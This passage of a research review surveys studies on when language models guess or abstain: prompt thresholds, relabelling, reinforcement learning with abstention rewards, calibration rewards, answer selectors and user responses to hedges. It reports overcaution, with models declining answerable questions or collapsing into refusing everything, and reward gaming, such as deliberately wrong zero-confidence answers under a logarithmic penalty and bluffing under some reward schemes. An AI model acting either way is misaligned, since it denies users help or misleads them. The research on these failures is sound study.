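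The next table compares this external threshold with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. The last two columns convert the published scores into points per 100 questions, using penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: answered / right | External threshold: answered / right | Points with the line | Points with the external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% / 82% | 46% / 71% | 5 | 18 |
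| 75% | 9% / 84% | 17% / 82% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 8% / 81% | 4% / 89% | −5 | 1 |

The external threshold did clearly better at 50%, mostly because it let the models answer far more questions. When Moon compared the two methods at the same coverage, neither was clearly better at selecting which questions to answer. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of. At 90%, the external threshold did better, but only slightly better than declining every question.

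For these results, Moon corrected P(True) using other questions from the same two collections. When the correction came from TriviaQA alone and the test questions came from PopQA, the method failed. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 29% of the questions and scored about −26 points per 100 questions, which implies only about half its answers were right. The "I abstain" line scored slightly above 0 on the same questions.

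The correction moves the cutoff on P(True) but doesn't change how the answers rank. A given P(True) meant a fairly high chance of being right on TriviaQA but a lower chance on PopQA, so the cutoff was too lenient on PopQA. A correction learned on PopQA was too strict when applied to TriviaQA, so the models lost some right answers, but their score didn't fall below 0.

A developer can reduce this problem by collecting marked answers to the kinds of questions users ask. In another experiment with the released OLMo 3, 100 marked answers were too few for the external threshold to beat declining everything at 75%, but 200 were enough. The problem is harder for public chatbots, because their users' questions vary far more than those in two trivia collections.

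### Changes during post-training

Moon's 12 versions also show how models change between stages of post-training. The first version of each model was trained on example replies, and the next was also trained on preferences between replies. After the preference training, all four models were more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while their accuracy hardly changed.

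The preference training seems to have made the probabilities more extreme without changing their order much. A single adjustment to the scale of each model's probabilities removed nearly all of the added miscalibration, and the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as they had before the training.

Yet all four models scored better under a stated threshold of 75% after preference training. OLMo 3 improved the most, from −0.79 to −0.28 points per question, and its abstention rate rose from 48% to 70%. So more extreme probabilities didn't lead to worse decisions about when to answer. Preference training may not have caused the improvement, since Moon compared released versions and didn't vary the training.

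### How much the wording matters

At the same threshold, models can abstain at very different rates depending on how the prompt words the rule. With a 75% threshold and no "I abstain" line, Moon's 12 versions abstained on 10% of questions under one paraphrase of the rule and 35% under another. They abstained on 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and only told them they could say "I don't know".

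Training a model on the rule didn't remove this sensitivity to the prompt's wording. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow the rule, as Kalai and colleagues worded it, at four thresholds. The trained model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% of them at a threshold of 30% to 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share it answered at the 75% threshold to 93%.

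Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a longer prompt that asks for the model's confidence, states the points for each outcome and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. When the model abstained, they made it give its best guess anyway, to see how many of those guesses were right.

On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions without special instructions, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The effect of a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain varied widely between models. The share of questions answered fell to 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama 3 8B, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%.

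Zong and colleagues also set some of the stated points to extreme values. The table includes the confidence threshold that each set of points implies for GPT-5 mini.

| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
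| 1 / −1 / 40 | Never answer | 78% | 32% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had almost no effect, although at 100 the model should have answered only when it was nearly certain. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still answered many questions when abstaining earned more than even a correct answer. Its decisions moved in roughly the right direction for two of the three changes, but it wasn't calculating the threshold.

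This seems to conflict with Moon's finding that a higher threshold barely changed abstention, since in that wording the threshold is also the reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining may matter more than how large the reward is. The extreme case in the table also differs, because it rewards abstaining far more than a right answer.

An option to abstain can also lead models to decline questions they could have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

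When Ling and colleagues replaced the option "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's response described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The models seem to have treated any spare option as a way to abstain.

Many of these abstentions may have been reasonable, although Ling and colleagues argue that much of the abstaining wasn't genuine uncertainty. They point out that the models got about 66% of these problems right once they could no longer abstain. But guessing would get 50% right, so a model that could solve only a third of the problems and guessed at the rest would get 67%. And if a wrong answer loses 3 points, a 66% chance of being right is too low to justify answering.

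The option to abstain had little effect on multiple-choice questions about science and medicine, where the models chose it at most 2.5% of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that it will have the same effect on factual questions as on logic problems.

### Why leading and small open models may differ

Unlike Moon's small models, the four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. Size may explain some of the difference. In three model families, the larger version responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 also scored 0.33 under the 75% rule, while the 7-billion version scored −0.80. But the larger version abstained on 40% of questions at a 50% threshold and 37% at a 90% threshold, so it scored well without following the threshold.

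The leading models also reason before they reply, so they can estimate a probability and compare it with the threshold. Most of the models Moon tested answered without reasoning first. When Moon tried a reasoning version of OLMo 3 on 100 questions, the model abstained on 35% at a threshold of 75% and 38% at a threshold of 90%, which is too small a difference to be sure of. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model of that size adjust to the threshold.

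The models in RiskEval hardly responded to penalties. Neither size nor reasoning explains this, since some of them were large reasoning models. One difference is that Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty, while Kalai and colleagues also stated the threshold. Yet Kalai and colleagues report similar results from a small test in which they stated penalties instead of rewards for abstaining. The request for a "best answer" and the much harder questions may also have contributed. Developers of commercial models may have trained them on similar scoring rules, but they publish too little about their training for anyone to check.

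Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o responded to a stated threshold but was too cautious, so a model can adjust to a threshold and still misjudge when to answer.

### What a prompt can do

Telling a model that it may decline to answer sometimes prevents many wrong answers, but a prompt does not reliably control how confident the model must be before it answers. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" can't assume that 90% of the answers will be right, and needs to measure accuracy on questions like those that users ask. The test also has to use the exact prompt that users will get, because a harmless-looking line about brevity can bring the wrong answers back.

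Open-rubric tests can show whether a model adjusts to a stated rule, but users rarely state one, as Kalai and colleagues concede. None of these experiments tests how well a model infers from the question itself how serious an error would be.

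## Can training reduce guessing without making models less useful?

A model may guess less after training because it needs more confidence before it answers, or because it has become better at separating questions it can answer from those it can't, an ability called discrimination. If it declines more of the questions it would get wrong, and no more of those it would get right, its discrimination has improved.

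### Relabelling what a model does not know

The simplest method fits the training examples to the model's own knowledge:

1. Ask the model many questions with known answers.
2. Keep the answer to each question that the model gets right, and replace the answer with "I don't know" where the model gets it wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model to imitate these examples.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version using the first LLaMA models, which are now outdated. By default, its method keeps the right answer in every example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. The paper treats replacing the answer as a variant, but later researchers often do this, as in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025).

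Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On factual questions about topics left out of training, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 77 out of 100 with their training method and 64 with ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion version scored 75 with their method and 78 with ordinary fine-tuning. On new topics, the method therefore seems to have made the larger model's confidence a better guide to which answers were right, but it did not reliably do so for the smaller one.

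The trained models also declined to answer 87% to 99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined 1% to 35%. These results include no answerable questions for comparison, so part of the difference could be because the trained models were less willing to answer any question.

### Measuring honesty before and after training

Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of relabelling on Llama 2 Chat 13B, another model of historical interest. They took 8,000 trivia questions, collected ten replies to each, and built training examples in different ways:

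- Absolute. If at least one of the ten replies is right, the example contains a right answer. Otherwise it contains "I don't know".
- Confidence-Verb. The cutoff is the same, but each answer begins with a phrase such as "I'm absolutely certain", chosen by how often the model was right.
- Multisample. All ten replies become examples, with "I don't know" in place of each wrong one. A question that the model gets right seven times yields seven answers and three abstentions.

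They then compared each model before and after training with two scores. The prudence score covers questions that the model failed to answer correctly both before and after training, and gives the share it now declines. The over-conservativeness score covers questions it used to get right, and gives the share it now declines. They combined the two as

honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

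Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong before training. After training, it declines 9 of the 60, so its over-conservativeness is 9/60, or 15%. Of the other 40, it now gets 4 right and 12 wrong, and declines 24. Its prudence is 24/36, or 67%, and its honesty score is ½ × (0.67 + (1 − 0.15)) = 76%.

A model that never declines scores 50%, because its prudence and over-conservativeness are both 0. A model that always declines also scores 50%, and one that declines at random scores 50% on average. Raising the threshold alone therefore can't lift the score above 50% unless the model has some ability to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't.

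The table gives prudence, over-conservativeness and honesty, in that order. The models trained only on TriviaQA questions, while Non-AmbigQA contains real search queries.

| Method | TriviaQA | Non-AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 34% / 13% / 61% | 20% / 5% / 57% |
| Absolute | 48% / 10% / 69% | 31% / 10% / 61% |
| Confidence-Verb | 59% / 11% / 74% | 51% / 14% / 69% |
| Multisample | 68% / 16% / 76% | 65% / 24% / 70% |

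After training with Absolute or Confidence-Verb, the model declined more of the TriviaQA questions it couldn't answer, and fewer of those it could, than it did with the prompt. Changing only the threshold for answering would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the abstentions became better targeted. The model may already have had the signal it needed and learned to use it. Multisample's advantage over Confidence-Verb looks more like the result of a higher threshold, since the model declined more questions of both kinds.

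The improvement partly transferred to Non-AmbigQA, but the Multisample model declined almost a quarter of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. The training worked well when the model clearly knew or clearly didn't know the answer. The Confidence-Verb model declined 80% of questions about scientific papers published after its training data ended, and only 4% of questions chosen because the model knew the answers.

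Honesty training hardly affected the model's helpfulness on other tasks. GPT-4 rated the model's replies to requests such as summaries and creative writing at 8.62 out of 10 before training, 8.61 after training with the Confidence-Verb method and 8.56 after training with the Multisample method.

### When the labels go out of date

The labels describe what a model knew before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes what it can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the questions it already answered best. The model's accuracy improved on 69% of the exam questions that it had originally got right less than half the time.

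Relabelling would have marked many of those questions "I don't know" and trained the model to decline them while it was learning to answer them. The researchers consider this a major cause of over-abstention. But an improvement may be small, so the 69% doesn't mean that all those labels had become wrong.

The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models both to decline harmful requests and to admit ignorance. Models trained to decline harmful requests first lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. Training models to admit ignorance first largely avoided this.

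### Keeping the answer and listing the doubts

A long reply can mix reliable claims with doubtful ones, so replacing all of it with "I don't know" would discard the reliable ones too. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called UNIT that keeps the reply and adds a list of its doubtful claims.

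They first checked whether ordinary instruction tuning makes replies less truthful as it makes them more helpful. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long, human-written answers full of specialised facts, then asked it to write 500 biographies. About 50% of the claims were true. Adding LIMA, a dataset designed to teach helpful replies, lowered this to 47% but raised the helpfulness score from 16 to 26. Removing unfamiliar facts from the training answers made replies more truthful but less helpful.

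GPT-4o scored helpfulness by comparing each reply with one from a model trained only on LIMA. It was instructed to disregard truthfulness, so an invented detail could raise a reply's score. For someone who wants correct information, removing doubtful facts may reduce helpfulness less than these scores suggest.

To build the UNIT examples, Wu and colleagues split each training answer into separate claims and estimated how uncertain the model was about each one. They left the answer unchanged and added a "reflection" section listing the claims whose uncertainty was in the top quarter. After training on these examples, the model wrote its own reflection sections, and its main answers were about as truthful and helpful as those from ordinary fine-tuning.

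UNIT therefore tries to show readers where the guesses are rather than reduce guessing. Its lists of uncertain claims reflected the model's uncertainty fairly well but were poor at identifying false claims. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that were listed and the share of true claims that were left off. This average ranged from 50% to 55%, and choosing claims at random would give 50%.

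At 53%, for example, a model might list 30% of its false claims and 24% of its true ones. In a biography with 50 of each, that is 15 false claims and 12 true ones, so a reader who checked only the list would miss 35 errors. Even the best possible cutoff on the uncertainty measure would have raised the average to only about 62%, so most of the weakness comes from the measure itself, which UNIT teaches the model to report.

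### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can give abstaining its own reward, which sets a confidence threshold for answering, as a test's scoring rule does. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Setting r to −0.5, 0 or 0.3 puts this threshold at 25%, 50% or 65%.

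In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of r on two small models. They used four-option questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and declined replies.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
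|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Neither model abstained when the reward for abstaining, r, was −0.5, which makes sense because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Abstention rose with the reward in both models, but Granite eventually declined every question.

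Before training, Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong when it had the option to abstain. Training with an abstention reward of 0.3 removed about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 17 right ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The model declined questions that were harder than average, so it wasn't declining at random, but it may only have become more cautious without getting better at judging which of its answers were right. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

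On open-ended maths problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, and rewards alone didn't change that, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies the model sometimes produces. So Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know".

The model then declined 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. With rewards alone, it had got 66% right and 34% wrong. The abstentions thus prevented 8 errors per 100 problems but also lost 31 right answers. Relabelling the problems the model had actually got wrong worked even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the number of abstentions in that training set, which led the model to decline about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began.

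### Reinforced hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li had better results on maths in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). Their method, reinforced hesitation, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained a separate version of Qwen3.5 4B for each value of λ. Values marked ≈ are calculated from their published figures.

| Training penalty λ | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
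|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | ≈89% | 11.4% | ≈0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | ≈6% |
| 10 | 91% | ≈63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The model trained with a penalty of 1 made about five fewer errors per 100 problems than the model trained without one, and gave only about one fewer right answer. It abstained mostly on problems it would otherwise have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 errors but also about 25 right answers, which looks like the effect of applying a much higher threshold to an imperfect signal.

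The comparison doesn't show whether training created the ability to sort problems or taught the model to use an ability it already had. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a model to state its confidence and applied a threshold to its stated confidence. This method did about as well as reinforced hesitation when errors carried no penalty, but worse when they did, so reinforced hesitation did more than reproduce a cutoff on stated confidence.

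Models sometimes decline problems they could solve. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles about who is lying, a model trained with a penalty of 1 solved 77.5% of the puzzles and declined 19.5%. When the researchers asked again each time it declined, up to 64 times in all, it solved 92.5% and declined only 0.5%. The model could solve most of the puzzles it had first declined, but the repeated attempts took more computation.

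Developers would rather have one model that adapts to any penalty than a separate model for each. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on maths problems, with prompts that stated different penalties. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

Learned caution can also depend on how a prompt is worded. Moon's threshold-trained OLMo 3 lost most of its caution when the prompt included one extra line requesting a short reply. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) similarly write in *Abstain-R1* that models taught to abstain through examples often behave differently when someone paraphrases the question.

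### Rewarding a useful explanation

Liang and colleagues also wanted abstentions to be more helpful. Their model, Abstain-R1, handles questions that leave out necessary information, such as a maths problem where the model must calculate x² + y but y is never defined. The model should decline to give a number and point out that y is missing.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples and then used reinforcement learning. On unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. On answerable questions, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for an abstention. The table shows results on their own test, including those for two versions of the model with part of the training removed.

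| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 19% | 9% | 1% |
| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50% | 23% | 59% | 44% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57% | 20% | 68% | 55% |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty for needless abstention | 46% | 36% | 82% | 64% |
| Abstain-R1 without unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning | 68% | 1% | 4% | 3% |

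Adding five examples to the prompt produced most of the increase in warranted abstentions. But Abstain-R1 did better than the prompted model in every column, so training also improved its ability to tell which questions to decline. Removing the penalty for needless abstention made the model decline more of both the questions it should decline and the ones it should answer, as changing its threshold for abstaining would.

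Abstain-R1 also declined more unanswerable questions on two tests it hadn't trained on, by 9 and 10 percentage points. But the training made it less accurate on answerable questions, even on the original test. The version trained only on answerable questions got 68% of them right, 10 points more than Abstain-R1.

The rewards work better for questions that lack the information needed to answer them than for questions about facts the model doesn't know. If the model recognises that a question has an answer but doesn't know it, a wild guess earns at least 0 and admitting ignorance earns −1. A developer who used the same rewards for obscure facts would train the model to bluff.

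### Why models can end up declining everything

Granite declined every exam question at one reward setting, and some of Gao and colleagues' training runs ended the same way. Che, Yuan and colleagues explain why in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

If a model answers with probability a, the training signal for this choice is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.001 when a is 0.1%. A model that has almost stopped answering produces hardly any answers for training to reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull back toward that model shrinks by the same factor.

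Collapse also requires that answering everything scores worse than abstaining. In addition, the model's choices on different questions must be linked, so that losses on hard questions make it less willing to answer easy ones. The first condition fits the exam results. Granite originally got 47% right and 53% wrong, for an average reward of −0.06. It did not stop answering when abstaining earned −0.25, but it mostly stopped at 0 and stopped completely at 0.3. Qwen's average reward was 0.35, and it kept answering at all four settings.

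This condition doesn't always lead to collapse. In the reinforced hesitation experiments, answering everything would also have lost points with a penalty of 10. The model trained with that penalty declined 97% of the easier logic puzzles early in training but then recovered. The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up declining everything.

Che and colleagues deliberately made a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model stop answering questions it could get right. They tracked 500 trivia questions that it got right at least 94% of the time when it had to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in the training mix, the median stayed at 100%, so the hard questions caused the drop, not a loss of knowledge about the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering,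 but recovered on most of the questions after more than 6,000 steps.

A developer could easily miss this, because the average reward rises towards 0 as the model stops making errors. Some common algorithms also distort the penalty by dividing each score by the spread of scores in its group. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, this division cancels out the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should train the model to answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but in such groups training pushes it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

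### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can avoid this kind of collapse by making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then applying a threshold afterwards. One such method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by Damani, Puri and colleagues. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

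c − (q − c)².

The amount subtracted is the squared error that the Brier score averages. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's reported confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore earns a higher expected reward by reporting its confidence accurately and by being right more often.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the choice of penalty matters. A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but it has no upper limit. Under it, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model earns more by not trying.

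Damani and colleagues observed this on a toy prediction task in which one possible reply was always wrong. Under the logarithmic penalty, the model nearly always gave that reply with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0. Under the RLCR reward, its accuracy was 34.4% and it was well calibrated, with a calibration error of only 0.02. However, its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The average squared error in its confidence was 0.22, compared with about 0.23 if it had reported 34% every time.

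Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration. If training rewards only calibration, a model that is right less than half the time could earn more reward by becoming less accurate and reporting lower confidence. They doubled the weight on correctness and trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

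The squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.22, but higher accuracy could explain much of that, so the drop is weak evidence of better discrimination. The researchers read the confidence from the model's activations, so the experiment also doesn't show that the model could state its confidence in words.

### Training a separate answer selector

Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to decide which of the model's answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3 14B, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026).

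The model gave four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The researchers then trained a copy with a small set of trainable weights to predict, from only the question and the answer, whether the answer was right. They used another 500 questions to adjust these predictions so that they were better calibrated. The selector showed an answer only if the predicted probability that it was right was above a threshold. For comparison, the researchers applied the same adjustment and thresholds to P(True), the original model's own estimate of the probability that an answer is right.

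The table gives averages for thresholds of 65% and 85%. The model and the selector were trained on TriviaQA questions but not on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
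| Adjusted P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than P(True) did, with fewer errors among them. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. Readjusting P(True) with the 8,000 marked answers brought no improvement, so the selector must have learned something about the questions and answers that P(True) didn't capture.

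The selector's extra coverage came mostly from the stricter 85% threshold, where it answered 21% of the questions with an error rate of 11%, while P(True) allowed only two answers out of 2,000. At 65%, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but 16% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23% for P(True).

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced guessing compared with telling the original model the threshold, but it wasn't clearly better than P(True). Results varied between training runs, and none of the changes the researchers tried consistently improved them. One difficulty is that training compares replies within a group. If every reply is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all their rewards equally and doesn't affect what the model learns. The 12 reinforcement learning runs took almost 24 hours in total, compared with less than 2 hours for the three selector runs.

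On new questions from NQ-Open, the selector still ranked answers better than P(True) did, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. But its calibration did not carry over, and it overestimated the answers' chances of being right. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of the answers it showed were right, so it scored below a system that always abstained.

Strict grading explains part of the shortfall. The researchers counted an answer as wrong unless it matched an accepted answer exactly. In a sample of 150 replies, a human reviewer found 40 that were right but had been marked as errors. With those corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to 0 to show whether answering was better or worse than always abstaining.

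## How do people respond when a model expresses doubt?

A hedge or an "I don't know" is useful only if people respond to it sensibly. To test this, researchers measure three outcomes that don't always change together: whether people follow the model's answer, whether their final decisions are right, and whether they like or trust the assistant.

### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer. Participants could use any source, including the web. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant that was right on four of the eight questions.

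One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems like..."). The researchers picked the hedged answers at random, so people could not use a hedge to tell whether an answer was wrong.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the assistant | Right final answers | Desire to use the assistant (1 to 5) |
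|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

People who saw first-person hedges followed the assistant less and made better decisions than those who saw none, but they were also less keen to use it. With impersonal hedges, none of these differences was statistically significant.

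This evidence for "I'm not sure" over "It's unclear" is weaker than it seems, because accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two hedged groups. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 85% for unhedged answers to 71% for hedged ones, a bigger drop than in the first-person group, where it fell from 80% to 73%.

Random hedges probably helped because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The assistant was also wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people rely on it less was likely to help, and people who had no assistant did best.

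### When doubt costs right answers

Hedges also led some people to reject correct answers. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 33% to 48% when the assistant was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the assistant was right. In the first-person group, accuracy rose from 44% to 52% when the assistant was wrong and fell from 92% to 89% when it was right.

If these rates held for a more accurate assistant, random impersonal hedges would lower people's accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time, and random first-person hedges would do so above about 74%. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the drop would be about 9 percentage points for impersonal hedges and 2 for first-person ones. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why an accurate model needs to hedge mainly on its wrong answers.

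Professionals can also discard good advice when it seems poorly supported. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians got 71% of questions right unaided and 83% with a model's help. It compares advice with and without a supporting citation and does not test hedging.

| Advice | Physician was wrong, model was right: physician switched | Physician was right, model was wrong: physician held firm |
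|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

When the model's advice had no citation, physicians avoided most of its errors but also passed up about two-thirds of the corrections they needed. Adding a citation led them to accept more of both. Citations mainly changed how readily physicians accepted advice, and did much less to help them tell good advice from bad.

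### Plain statements sound confident

A model can sound confident without saying that it is. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply from an assistant called Marvin. They chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty, and about as often when it used a plain opening such as "The answer is". When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Since models rarely hedge unless asked to, most of their guesses will sound confident to readers.

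Zhou and colleagues also studied repeated use. Three more groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had decided correctly. Relying on a right answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1, and looking up the answer instead scored 0.

When Marvin sounded sure of every right answer and unsure of every wrong one, people made the correct choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, although by then Marvin's wording was fully reliable. A third group instead saw five right answers expressed with doubt. They did worse than the second group at first (66%) but recovered to 98%.

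False confidence therefore did more lasting damage than needless doubt. People who had seen false confidence also became slightly more likely to rely on answers that Marvin had marked as doubtful. But the groups were small. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, so the near-perfect scores probably overstate how well ordinary users would do.

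### What people infer from explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well a model conveys its confidence to readers. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. These models are now outdated, but the experiment is mainly about the readers.

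Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. The readers' estimates separated the two with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers trusted the answers much more when the wording was more certain. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them judge which answers were correct. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the stated level of certainty.

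Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the cases in which readers had happened to see such wording. In those cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had learned when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to choose a better answer. The people in the medical experiment could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their decisions.

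### Do people prefer a wrong answer to none?

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people in the United States to each rate 18 replies written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some replies were true, some were deliberately false, and some said only "I'm unable to answer that question." One group saw no refusals, while the others saw two or four.

People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated false answers about 0.8 points lower for accuracy than true ones on a 5-point scale. But bare refusals averaged only 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction, and false answers scored roughly 1.6 points higher than refusals overall.

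However, the groups hardly differed in their overall ratings of the assistant, which covered trust, competence and usefulness. People can dislike individual refusals without thinking less of the assistant. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated refusing assistants about 0.4 points lower. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

Refusals didn't make people trust the assistant's other answers more. People were right not to, because half of those answers were false in every group, so the refusals hadn't made them more reliable. Nahar and colleagues take the result to mean that users don't recognise caution as a sign of discernment, but the experiment can't show whether people would trust an assistant more if its caution did remove errors. The participants also had no need for the answers and lost nothing by accepting a false one.

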